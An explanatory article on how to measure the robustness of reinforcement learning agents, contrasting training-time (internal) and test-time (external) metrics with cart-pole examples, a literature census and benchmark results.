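# Measuring the robustness of reinforcement learning during training and after it

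## What internal and external measures are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Engineers apply the method to robots, power grids, traffic signals and data networks. Before they let a trained system control a machine, they want to know whether it is robust, meaning that it will keep working when, for example, a sensor is noisy or a load is heavier than expected. Researchers offer two kinds of measures as evidence of robustness. Internal measures describe the training process, including how fast and how steadily reward rose and how much training runs differed from one another. External measures describe what the trained system does, including how often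 it fails, how far it strays from its course, and how much performance it loses when conditions change. A system can train smoothly and still fail as soon as its sensors do, so it matters which kind of measure supports a claim of robustness.

### A pole on a cart

*Cart Pole*, a practice task in the reinforcement learning software library Gymnasium, can illustrate the terms. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At every time step, the learner reads the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed. All four readings start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole starts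 within about three degrees of upright.

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), is the rule by which it chooses: it gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes the policy, and learning consists of adjusting the network's weights. The *return* is the total reward collected in one episode, and the aim of learning is a policy with a high expected return:

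$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at time *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's response. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, which can make a bad policy look better than it is. With γ = 1, the return on the cart-pole task is the number of steps the pole stayed up, 500 at most. With γ = 0.99, a full episode of 500 steps has a return of about 99.3 and an episode that fails at step 200 has a return of about 86.6, which is only 13 percent lower.

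A *training run* is one complete execution of the learning algorithm, from a starting point set by a random seed to a final policy. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) describe a run as a sequence of updates to the agent and add that separate runs share no information. Running the same program with ten seeds produces ten training runs, ten final policies and ten *training curves*, each a record of performance over one run. Once training stops, the engineer can freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change, and test it. Each test execution, lasting one episode or a fixed number of steps, is a *rollout*. A frozen policy's returns still vary between rollouts, because the starting state varies and the policy may choose actions at random.

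The reward recorded during training and the reward of a frozen policy are different quantities, even when both come from the same environment. A learning agent has to explore, so it sometimes takes an action other than the one it currently rates best. The training curve often records the reward of this exploring policy while its weights are still changing. Researchers can test a frozen policy any number of times, under *nominal conditions* (the environment as specified for training) or under a *disturbance* (a specified departure from those conditions, such as noise on the angle reading).

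### Stability, robustness and resilience

The labels "internal" and "external" come from *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience* (2022), a literature review by Laura Pullum of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Pullum looked for every metric that researchers had applied to these three properties in reinforcement learning. She found little agreement on what the three words meant, and chose working definitions before counting the metrics.

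She defines *stability* as a property of the learning algorithm, meaning that a small change in the training set results in a similar model. She takes this definition from a 2011 study of bagging, which trains many models on resampled versions of the same data. It suits bagging because the training set is fixed and can be altered slightly, but it fits reinforcement learning less well, since the agent usually gathers its own data and one different push on the cart changes every observation that follows. A workable definition for reinforcement learning is therefore broader and covers how little the course or result of learning varies over time, between runs, or after small changes in the training data.

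Pullum borrows the term *robustness* from software engineering, where a robust program performs well under ordinary conditions and also under unusual ones that stress its designers' assumptions. This makes robustness a property of the model that learning produces. The definitions of robustness and stability also suggest different statistics: Pullum would judge robustness by, for example, the loss (the size of the model's errors) over all data sets, and stability by the variance of that loss. She reports that *resilience* is mostly used for machine learning systems already in production, where it means robustness to different data sets and to data added later.

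On the cart-pole task, training ten policies with different seeds tests stability, and adding noise to the angle sensor tests robustness. Neither result implies the other. A stable algorithm may produce ten nearly identical policies that all drop the pole when the sensor is noisy, and an unstable algorithm may produce nine useless policies and one that is very robust.

Authors often fail to distinguish "stability" from "robustness". Pullum lists nine robustness papers by number that use the terms interchangeably, and says that several others do so in a general way. In her collection, 104 of the 169 robustness papers mention stability, and 50 of the 76 stability papers mention robustness. But a paper can mention both concepts without confusing them, so the nine papers she lists are stronger evidence of confusion.

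The problem has outlived her review. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, collected definitions and again found no consensus, although for robustness the definitions differ mainly in what the system should withstand. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who on this account introduced the term "robust reinforcement learning", had input disturbance and modelling errors in mind. Garud Iyengar's work from about the same time concerned ambiguity in the transition probabilities, that is, in how the environment responds to an action. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez themselves widen the notion to uncertainty in any information the agent receives. They also give the standard mathematical form, the robust Markov decision process, which looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case:

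$$\max_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathscr{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The set 𝒫 contains every version of the environment's behaviour that the designer wants to allow for. If 𝒫 includes all pole masses from half to double the nominal mass, the policy's score is its lowest expected return across those masses.

For resilience, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer a sharper definition than Pullum's. They work on teams of agents, a field in which they say authors often conflate the two terms, and they take their cue from control theory, ecology and economics, where resilience means recovery. In simplified notation, with *G* for the discounted return and *u* for a disturbance drawn at random from a chosen set, they score a fixed policy π in two ways:

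$$\text{Robustness}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\,G \text{ from an ordinary start } s_0,\ \text{with } u \text{ acting}\,\big]$$

$$\text{Resilience}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\,G \text{ from the disturbed state } s_u,\ \text{with } u \text{ gone}\,\big]$$

In the robustness formula, a disturbance *u* acts while the policy runs. In the resilience formula, the policy starts in the state $s_u$ that the disturbance left behind and runs without further disturbance. On the cart-pole task, constant sensor noise tests robustness, while tipping the pole to eight degrees and then leaving the system alone tests resilience. Gymnasium makes a version of the resilience test easy because the user can widen the range of starting states. Li and colleagues describe policies that had one property without the other. Some recovered from many odd starting states but failed under persistent noise. Others coped with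 continuous noise but could not recover from an unusual position, often because they had encountered few such positions in training.

Both formulas give an average return, whereas the robust Markov decision process uses the worst case. Neither formula compares the disturbed return with the nominal return. A policy that falls from 500 steps to 300 under noise therefore scores higher than one that lasts 250 steps with or without noise. Which policy is more robust depends on whether robustness means a high return under noise or a small drop from the nominal return.

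"Stability" varies in meaning more than the other two words. For Chan and colleagues it means low variability within a single training run, with smooth improvement rather than sudden swings. For a control engineer, a stable system is one that settles at its target and stays there. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, measures stability by how little behaviour changes when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning, and uses a separate metric, rebound, for recovery. Because the word can describe a learning algorithm, a single training curve, a physical system under control or a finished agent, calling a method "stable" without further explanation is ambiguous.

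### What Pullum counted

Pullum searched the preprint server arXiv and two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Each query combined "reinforcement learning" with robustness, stability or resilience and with a word for measurement, such as "metric", "index" or "score". She completed the searches by 31 October 2020, and they returned 16,015 items. She removed irrelevant material, which left 699 items, then duplicates, which left 580, and then entries for whole conference proceedings, which left 546. She also dropped papers that were not about reinforcement learning, did not address the relevant property, or contained neither metrics nor theory. This left 248 papers from 2002 to 2020: 169 on robustness, 76 on stability and 3 on resilience. They cover 53 fields of application. Robotics is the largest, and the smallest include sheep herding and a space telescope.

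She sorted the approaches into theoretical ones, which prove something about the system, and quantitative ones, which measure it. She split the quantitative approaches into two kinds. *Internal* approaches measure aspects within the model, such as its training. Her examples are the value of rewards over time and the number of episodes until convergence, when learning settles down. *External* approaches measure the model's performance, such as how much its accuracy varies or how often it fails.

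Pullum recorded 83 internal and 142 external classifications, and a paper could have both. Robustness papers account for 69 of the internal classifications and 103 of the external ones, and stability papers account for 14 and 36. The three resilience papers are all external. Since 160 robustness papers took a quantitative approach, at least 12 of them must have used both kinds of measure.

The following table lists the main types of metric. The counts are Pullum's, and the cart-pole examples illustrate each type in a familiar setting.

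| Side | Type of metric | Entries | What it could be for the cart-pole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Reward or score statistics (size, mean, variance, time to a threshold, episode duration) | 75 | Episodes until the average return first passes 450 |
| Internal | Policy entropy | 2 | How random the choice between left and right still is |
| Internal | Variation in the weights that approximate the control strategy | 2 | How much the weights still change from update to update |
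| Internal | Convergence rate | 2 | How quickly the training curve levels off |
| Internal | Four others, one entry each (Lyapunov criteria, policy weight, regret, Wasserstein bounds) | 4 | Regret: reward lost relative to the best possible policy |
| External | Variation in performance other than accuracy, precision or recall | 39 | Spread of the cart's final position |
| External | Error, failure or success rate | 28 | Share of episodes in which the pole falls |
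| External | Tracking or estimation error | 23 | Mean deviation of the pole from vertical |
| External | Network measures such as delay and delivery ratio | 15 | None |
| External | Accuracy, precision and recall | 12 | None |
| External | All other types | 30 | Number of steps completed |

Reward or score statistics make up 75 of the 85 entries for internal measures, or 88 percent. Among the exceptions, two papers used policy entropy. In the title of one of them, *Why global performance is a poor metric for verifying convergence of multi-agent learning* (2009), Sherief Abdallah objected to the kind of measure used in the other 75 entries. External measures vary far more because they depend on the application. A controller for insulin doses needs a measure of blood glucose, and a driving system needs a measure of the time gap to the car ahead.

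These numbers show rough proportions but are too imprecise for fine comparisons. Some totals differ slightly between the text and the tables of the review, and Pullum (2023), the published version under the same title, corrects a few of them. The reference list also includes one article, on the control of a nuclear steam supply system, three times among the stability papers, twice classified as both quantitative and theoretical and once as theoretical only. So there are slightly fewer than 248 distinct papers, and the classification was partly a matter of judgement. The counts cover research up to October 2020, so they cannot show how common any metric is today.

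### Proof in place of measurement

Seventy-nine of the classifications are theoretical, and most of these papers rely on Lyapunov theory, a method from the study of dynamical systems. It involves finding a function *L* of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and showing that the policy makes it shrink at every step, $L(s_{t+1})<L(s_t)$. Similarly, a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy until it comes to rest at the bottom. For the cart-pole task, the target would be an upright pole on a centred cart. Pullum found Lyapunov theory in 50 of 82 theoretical entries, 35 of them on stability and 15 on robustness. Another 10 were proofs of convergence to a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), and 8 were bounds on errors or values.

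Finding *L* is difficult for a learned policy. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) start from the value function, which gives the expected return from each state onward and which many learning algorithms already estimate. They add a correction term learned by a neural network. They also relax the condition so that *L* need only fall on average over several steps, because a good controller may let the pole lean a little further before bringing it back, which can break the classical condition. With these changes, they certified policies trained on two standard collections of control tasks. A proof of this kind can cover every state in a region, including those that no test rollout visited. But it holds only for the dynamics it assumes, so it doesn't cover a robot whose dynamics have changed because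 of a worn joint.

### Two questions in one label

Pullum uses two criteria to distinguish internal from external measures. One is whether they measure quantities inside the model, such as weights and gradients, or the model's behaviour in its environment. The other is whether the measurement takes place during training or after it. When presenting the results of her review, she describes internal approaches as measuring aspects within the model. In the discussion, she bases the classification on whether an approach evaluated the training phase or the test or operational phases. The two criteria agree for many measures, but they can differ.

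| | Quantities inside the model | Behaviour in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **During training** | Policy entropy; size of weight changes; attention to input features, tracked over training | Reward curve; episodes to a threshold; *disturbance test at checkpoints* |
| **After training** | *Sensitivity analysis of the finished network* | Failure rate; return under sensor noise; recovery from an unusual state |

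Reward is not part of the model. The environment provides it in response to what the agent does. The 75 reward-based entries that dominate the census's internal measures therefore measure behaviour, and they count as internal only because someone recorded them during training.

The entries in italics do not fit neatly under "internal" or "external". Suppose an engineer saves a copy of the cart-pole policy after every 10,000 training steps, adds noise to the angle sensor and counts how often each copy drops the pole. The test takes place during training, but it measures performance under a disturbance, just as a test of the finished policy would. Each result is best described as an external measure of one frozen copy, and the series of results as an internal measure, because the series shows how robustness develops as the agent learns.

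In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combine such a test with measurements inside the network. They compared four learning algorithms on Atari games. For Breakout, they changed the colours of the bricks and other parts of the screen, and checked at intervals during training how well the agents coped. They also computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the network's decision, and summed them over objects such as the ball and the paddle. They used the same inputs throughout, so any change in the resulting profile had to come from a change in the weights.

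The sensitivity analysis of a finished network has the opposite problem. For the cart-pole policy, one could compute how strongly the probability of pushing left responds to a tiny change in the angle reading. This measure is internal by Pullum's first criterion, because it concerns something within the model, but external by her second, because training is over. The same is true of most work with saliency maps, which, as Beylier and colleagues note, researchers typically apply to a few isolated frames from agents that have finished training.

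How much such an analysis reveals about robustness depends on also testing the policy's behaviour. A policy may be extremely sensitive near the upright position, where a slight error in the angle flips the decision from left to right, and still keep the pole up, because a wrong push does little harm there and the next push can correct it. High sensitivity in the network is therefore a reason to suspect fragile behaviour and test for it. Beylier and colleagues build this caution into their method because, they argue, attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses the features it attends to. They cite a survey by Atrey and colleagues, which found that only 7 percent of claims drawn from such maps had been tested experimentally.

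*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also analyses the sensitivity of finished policies without looking inside them. It uses Lyapunov exponents, which are different from the Lyapunov functions above. If the distance between two trajectories that start from almost the same state grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, then λ is the exponent, and a positive value means that a tiny initial difference becomes a large one later. In the paper's experiments, a single small change to the state could have a large effect on the performance of trained policies, even when their average performance was good. The exponent belongs in the bottom right cell of the table, with the failure rates, because it describes the trajectory that the policy and its environment produce together.

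Chan and colleagues avoid most of the trouble by classifying evaluation only by when it happens, "during training" or "after learning". During training they look at variability across time within one run and across runs, and after learning they look at variability across the rollouts of a fixed policy. For each kind of variability, they measure the spread of the results and how bad the worst ones are. All seven of their metrics take performance scores as input, so they all belong in the behaviour column of the table, and no one has to decide what counts as being inside the model. However, the scheme has no category for entropy, weights or saliency.

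A paper that Pullum classified as external shows why the plainer labels help. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019), as the paper by Chen Tessler, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor is now titled, studies ways to make training more stable. It adopts the metrics of Chan and colleagues for single runs: the spread of performance within a sliding window, and the average of the worst declines in performance during training. In the table above, these are measurements during training. Pullum read a version from February 2020, which may have differed. If it contained the same metrics, "external" is the opposite of the correct label, a mistake that would have been hard to make if the label had been "during training".

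Neither set of terms covers the test conditions. Chan and colleagues ran their frozen policies in the training environment, so the results measure the policies' reliability under nominal conditions. These are external measures in every sense, but they do not yet measure robustness to anything in particular.

### When training reward is evidence of robustness

Pullum defines robustness as a property of the trained model. Yet 69 of the robustness papers in her census have an internal measure, and nearly all of these measures are statistics of reward. Few papers have both internal and external measures. Of the 160 robustness papers with a quantitative approach, 103 have an external measure, and the other 57, more than a third, have only internal ones. Some of these 57 have aims that data from training seem unable to address. Pullum also recorded what each paper's system was meant to withstand,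 and five of the 17 robustness papers on differences between training and later use have only internal measures.

The figure of 57 is probably too high a count of papers that report only training curves. Pullum's category is "reward or score", which could easily include scores from tests with disturbances run after training. Even so, the tension is real, and we can resolve it by asking what the reward measured. Reward during training bears on robustness in at least three situations.

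In the simplest case, training returns measure robustness because the disturbance was present while the agent learned. If every training episode of the cart-pole task adds noise to the angle sensor, the training curve records returns under that noise, and a high curve means that the policy copes with it. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments for robust reinforcement learning, includes such curves for a simulated running robot, showing average reward over the training steps at several strengths of disturbance. The policy is still exploring and changing during training, however, so the final policy needs its own test. The curve also measures robustness only to the disturbance used in training. In a study of more than 82,000 experiments, Li and colleagues found that policies robust to noise in the actions of all agents may fail when a single agent receives noisy observations.

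In other cases the claim concerns the learning algorithm, such as whether an agent can still learn the task when part of the reward signal is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, a paper on Pullum's list, studies this question. She found only internal measures in it, which is reasonable because the disturbance affects the learning process. The curve must show the true reward, though, because a curve of the corrupted reward would mix the agent's success with the added error. *Robust Gymnasium* also has a test that corrupts the reward after training. An ordinary frozen policy reads only the state, so this corruption changes its score but not its actions.

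The remaining case is a system that keeps learning while in use. A program that learns as it adjusts a power network from day to day has no frozen policy to test, and its training record is also its operating record. Chan and colleagues point out that unpredictable performance during learning can be costly or even dangerous in such applications. A sudden drop in performance during learning is then a failure in service, so internal and external measures are the same.

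None of this covers the common case of an agent that trains under nominal conditions and later meets disturbances it has never seen. Li and colleagues found that agents that performed better under nominal conditions were also more robust and resilient to mild disturbances, but that this link weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. The cart-pole task suggests one reason the link weakens. Every step earns a reward of 1 whether the pole is upright or leaning at 11 degrees. A policy that holds the pole within one degree of vertical and a policy that lets it swing almost to the limit both collect a total reward of 500, and their training curves can be identical, but a light knock that the first policy absorbs will end the episode for the second.

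## Deciding what should be robust, and to what

If an engineer says only that a cart-pole controller is robust, her claim is too vague to test. She could mean the learning algorithm or the one policy that will run on the machine, and she could mean that it is robust to a noisy sensor, a heavier pole or a faulty reward signal. These claims call for different experiments, so she has to choose one before she chooses a metric.

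### An algorithm, a policy or a system that keeps learning

A claim about an algorithm matters to people who will run the algorithm again, such as researchers who compare methods or a company that trains a new controller for every warehouse. Suppose ten seeds produce ten cart-pole policies, and with a noisy angle sensor nine keep the pole up while the tenth drops it at once. Someone who tested only the first policy, even for a million episodes, would not learn about the tenth. The claim therefore needs evidence from several training runs, with a noise test of every final policy. Internal measures also help, because they show how long the next run is likely to take and how often runs collapse.

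When an engineer has trained ten policies and will install one, a claim about that policy's robustness hardly depends on the other nine. She needs to freeze the policy she will install and run many rollouts under the disturbances it will meet. If it passes, an uneven training curve is no reason to reject it.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of evidence in *RobustRLlib*, which presents a library of robust reinforcement learning algorithms and a benchmark for comparing them. In the main comparison, they train each algorithm with five seeds and test every resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition, so the results support claims about the algorithms. In another experiment, they start with a single pretrained robot model, π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. They train it further on recorded demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery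 into a computer mouse, then disturb it in eight ways. Those results describe only one trained model, because a second round of training might have produced a model with other weaknesses.

A system that keeps learning in use has no final policy to test. Pullum's collection includes a paper on one such system, for the lifelong control of an off-grid power network. The controller is meant to cope with failures during operation, and the paper uses a statistic of reward as its metric.

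On the cart-pole task, one could double the pole's mass after episode 1,000, let the agent keep learning, and record how far its performance falls and how many episodes it takes to recover. Testing a frozen copy under the same change shows what continued learning contributes. If both fall to 300 steps and only the learning agent returns to 500, learning produced the recovery. If the learning agent does worse than the frozen copy, continued learning is harmful, and testing only the frozen copy would have made the system look safer than it is.

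Whichever claim the engineer makes, she also has to say which aspect of performance must hold up. Chen and colleagues tested controllers for a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer, under conditions outside the ranges used in training. One controller was trained with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics from episode to episode. Another was trained with SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes. Both had a success rate of 99.6 percent, but the SPiDR controller stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84 percent of episodes and the first controller in none. The first controller is therefore robust at opening drawers, but not at doing so without wearing out the arm.

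### Naming the disturbance

Pullum recorded the aims of the quantitative papers, and the most common was robustness to changes in the operating environment, with 41 entries. Uncertainty and disturbances in the environment had 35, altered inputs 20, differences between training and later use 19, errors in model parameters 16, and adversarial attacks 14. Another 35 entries were for papers with no stated aim. A paper could have several aims, so the 204 entries do not represent 204 separate papers.

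Of the 35 papers without an aim, 21 are stability papers by Pullum's lists, or half of all the quantitative papers on stability. The omission matters less in these, because a paper about variation between training runs does not have to name an outside disturbance, although it should state what it varied. The other 14 are robustness papers, about 9 percent of the 160 with a quantitative approach, and in those the omission is serious.

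An algorithm can be the most robust to one disturbance and not to another, so calling it "the most robust" is incomplete without naming the disturbance. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared four algorithms on the cart-pole task. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are standard algorithms, while RARL and RAP train the agent against opponents that learn to push it off balance. With no disturbance, all four performed about equally well. RARL scored highest when random noise was added to the actions, and PPO scored highest when it was added to the observations. PPO also coped best with a constant extra force on the cart, up to about 5 newtons.

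The effect of a disturbance also depends on its pattern over time, as well as on which signal it affects. A false observation that lasted two time steps had no effect on any of the four algorithms, even when the error was very large. When the error rose and reset in a sawtooth pattern throughout the episode, all four struggled and their scores soon fell to zero. The algorithms' rankings are somewhat uncertain, because Glossop started every test from the same state and the gaps under random noise were small. She also points out that SAC sometimes scored higher by failing sooner, because her score divides by the number of steps completed. But the difference between the effects of the two observation errors is too large for these details to explain.

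Pullum's categories are too broad to make these distinctions. Sensor noise could count as environmental uncertainty or as an altered input, and "adversarial attack" describes how someone chooses the disturbance but not what it changes. Chen and colleagues separately specify where each disturbance enters the system, which quantity it changes, how its values are chosen, how large it is, how often it is redrawn and whether it varies on a schedule. They also include a random seed so that others can reproduce the disturbance.

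How often a random error is redrawn can by itself change the result. If the cart-pole angle sensor has a random error of about one degree that changes at every step, the resulting mistakes largely cancel out. If the error stays fixed for a whole episode, the policy steers the pole towards the wrong angle and may drive the cart steadily towards the edge of the track.

One also cannot compare the sizes of different disturbances by how much they alter the input. In the battery task, the strongest blur changed the camera image by only 13 percent, yet it cut performance to a third of its nominal value. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. So a claim that the model tolerates "moderate image disturbance" would be meaningless.

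### Disturbances that act only through training

Sensor noise, a delayed motor and a heavier pole all affect a frozen policy while it runs, but a faulty reward changes only its score. Suppose a fault subtracts 1.5 from every reward in the cart-pole task. Each step then earns −0.5, so the return is highest when the pole falls as soon as possible, and an agent trained under this fault will learn to drop it. A policy frozen before the fault still balances the pole for 500 steps, but its recorded return falls from 500 to −250.

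Delayed reward is an even clearer example. If rewards accumulate and are delivered every 64 steps, with any remainder delivered at the end of the episode, a frozen policy's undiscounted return doesn't change. An agent that is still learning has a much harder task, because it has to work out which of the last 64 pushes led to the reward.

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen and colleagues by default train on the nominal task, freeze the final policy and only then introduce the disturbance. When the reward is corrupted or delivered late, they instead apply the fault during training and test the resulting policy under nominal conditions.

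They apply these faults to Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In separate sets of training runs, they add normally distributed noise, uniform noise or a constant error to the reward. To make the three comparable, they set the size of each to 0.5. Uniform noise between −*a* and *a* has a standard deviation of $a/\sqrt{3}$, so *a* must be about 0.866. In the delay tests, accumulated reward arrives every 4, 16, 32 or 64 control steps. Each step lasts 8 milliseconds, so the longest interval is about half a second.

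A test that corrupts rewards during training needs a comparison group of policies trained with correct rewards. It always measures the robustness of the algorithm, because every corrupted run produces a new policy. The result therefore cannot show that a policy trained last month is robust to reward errors. An ordinary frozen policy doesn't use rewards, so errors in them can't affect it. However, a faulty reward can ruin a system that keeps learning after deployment. Reward errors can also affect a frozen policy that receives recent rewards as part of its input, because they reach it as false observations.

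Some of Pullum's smaller categories also belong here. Five entries concern differences in training data or in the starting point of training, neither of which can affect a policy after training ends. The 16 entries on model parameters partly concern hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning algorithm, such as the size of each update step. Testing robustness to a hyperparameter requires training again with a different value.

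### What the RobustRLlib benchmark found

The benchmark has 273 disturbance settings, and its main comparison tests 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on 220 of them. The tasks include walking, reaching, navigating a maze and driving. Chen and colleagues change one quantity at a time, at four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the levels are changes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in gravity, body shape or motor strength. Each score is a return converted to a common scale, on which 0 usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a good reference policy. On average, the robust algorithms score 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups' scores fall as the changes grow.

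Part of this lead comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three methods learn a model of the environment from stored data and train on the trajectories it generates. As a group, they beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points. But all three extend IQL, one of the stronger standard algorithms, and they beat IQL by only 2.5 points, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero.

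The algorithms also trained for different lengths of time. ATLA, which trains PPO against an adversary that falsifies its observations, ran for about 5 million steps, while plain PPO ran for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA paper had it, but the extra training may explain some of ATLA's gain. The version of SAC with domain randomisation had already trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10 percent, which covers the mildest test level. For that algorithm, only the higher levels measure robustness to new conditions.

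Chen and colleagues also found that methods often don't perform best against the disturbances they were designed for. An extended version of ATLA, designed for false observations, came first against those but also against disturbed actions. Domain randomisation, designed for changes in physics, also led when actions arrived late. A method's stated purpose is therefore weak evidence of what it withstands, so an engineer should test it against the disturbance she expects.

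Results for single disturbances also don't reliably predict results for combinations. Chen and colleagues took a set of variations in mass, friction, motor strength and timing from a project on real humanoid robots and applied them to Hopper. They made a similar combination for a robot arm that pushes an object. Their two strongest algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores, and the combination lowered scores more than any single variation did. On Hopper, delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds, although actions were only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) late. A late correction makes a balancing robot fall, but it might only slow down a machine that stands firmly on the floor.

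### Pullum's decision tree

Pullum arranged the results of her review as a decision tree to help readers choose a metric. The reader selects a behaviour (stability, robustness or resilience), then a field of application, then what the system should withstand, then a kind of metric (external, internal or theoretical). The last level lists the metrics that papers in that branch have used.

Pullum's example is a control system that will face changes in its operating environment. The user selects robustness, then general control, then changes in the operating environment. The external metric in this branch is "blood glucose response", which she rejects as irrelevant to the system. She recommends Lyapunov theory, the size of the stability region (roughly, the range of states from which the system returns to its target) and guarantees on value. In the published version, she adds error bounds.

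The blood-glucose metric appears because the tree sorts metrics by the papers that used them. It comes from a paper on robust control that Pullum filed under general control. Of the 14 robustness papers in that field, it is the only one that her table of quantitative aims lists under changes in the operating environment, so the quantitative branch draws on a single paper. Another general-control paper, on spacecraft trajectories, measures tracking error, which would suit almost any controller. But its aim was to withstand environmental uncertainty, so a user who follows Pullum's example never sees it. Many other branches must also draw on a single paper, since 28 of the 53 fields have only one citation.

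The tree is a useful index of what researchers have measured, and it can help users find candidate metrics if they also look in neighbouring branches. It cannot show whether a metric was a good choice. It also has no level for where a disturbance acts, and users must choose between stability and robustness at the first level, even though some claims involve both, such as the claim that an algorithm reliably produces noise-tolerant policies.

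The table below starts from the claim and the disturbance instead, with the cart-pole task as the example.

| Claim | Disturbance | Measurements required |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm produces policies that tolerate sensor noise | Noise on the angle reading during use | Several nominal training runs; tests of every final policy with and without noise; spread of results between runs |
| This policy tolerates sensor noise | Noise on the angle reading during use | Many rollouts of the frozen policy with and without noise |
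| This policy copes with a heavier pole and a slow motor together | Changed mass and delayed actions | Rollouts of the frozen policy with each disturbance alone and with both |
| The algorithm learns the task despite a faulty reward | Corrupted or delayed reward during training | Several runs with the fault and several without; nominal tests of all final policies, scored with the true reward |
| The algorithm does not depend on a lucky seed or setting | Different seeds, hyperparameters or training data | Several runs at each setting; training curves; nominal tests of all final policies |
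| The system recovers when the pole becomes heavier | Change of mass while learning continues | Performance before and after the change; depth and length of the drop; a frozen copy for comparison; repeated trials |
| The system survives a faulty reward in service | Corrupted reward while learning continues | Operating record scored with the true reward; a frozen copy for comparison; repeated trials |

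## Measuring the training process

An engineer needs training curves from several runs to claim that an algorithm learns reliably. Those curves depend partly on choices she makes before training starts: how often she scores the agent, what she varies between runs, and whether she takes the scores from training itself or from separate tests.

### What to record

Scores from training itself take the least extra work to collect. In their experiments with simulated robots, Chan and colleagues averaged the returns of recent training episodes, a method they call online evaluation. In offline evaluation, the engineer pauses training at intervals, copies the policy and runs the frozen copy in separate test episodes, usually without exploration.

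Online and offline scores can differ a lot. If a cart-pole agent makes one push in ten at random during training, it may drop the pole at step 200 even though a frozen copy without the random pushes would last all 500 steps. An online score also averages over episodes from slightly different policies, so the curve is smoother and a sudden collapse shows up late. Online scores suit a system that keeps learning in service, while offline scores suit a policy that the engineer will freeze. The engineer should report which kind she used and how many rollouts each offline score averages, since a mean of three rollouts varies more than a mean of thirty.

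Sometimes the reward is the wrong thing to record. In *Less is more?*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. The attacker and the defender both act within each time step, but the reward depends only on the state at the end of the step. If the attacker takes over a computer and the defender restores it before the step ends, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. Bates et al. therefore added a score based on the network's state after every action. The score also let them compare agents trained with different reward functions, whose reward curves have different units.

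The engineer should keep the full curves as well as the summary figures. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some of the summary figures in *RHYVE*, their study of how to use reward functions written by language models, came from different logging routines. They recalculated the final scores from the full curves to make them comparable.

### Ups and downs within one run

Chan and colleagues propose five metrics for the training phase, three of which describe a single run. An invented training curve with ten evaluations shows how these three differ.

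| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Change from the previous score | | 30 | 30 | 20 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 25 | 15 | −5 |
| Drop from the best score so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

*Dispersion across time* measures how unevenly the score moves. Let $R_t$ be the score at evaluation *t* and $d_t=R_t-R_{t-1}$ the change since the previous evaluation. The metric is the interquartile range (IQR) of these changes within a sliding window, which is the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles:

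$$\text{Dispersion across time}=Q_{75}(d_t)-Q_{25}(d_t)$$

If one window covers the whole invented curve, the changes in ascending order are −10, −10, −10, −5, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 30. The 25th percentile is −10 and the 75th is 25, so the IQR is 35.

The metric uses changes in score so that steady improvement does not count as variability. If a curve climbs from 0 to 90 in equal steps of 10, its scores have an IQR of 45, but its changes are all equal and so have an IQR of zero. Chan and colleagues chose the IQR over the standard deviation because training scores are rarely normally distributed. Often many lie near the starting level and many others near the final level.

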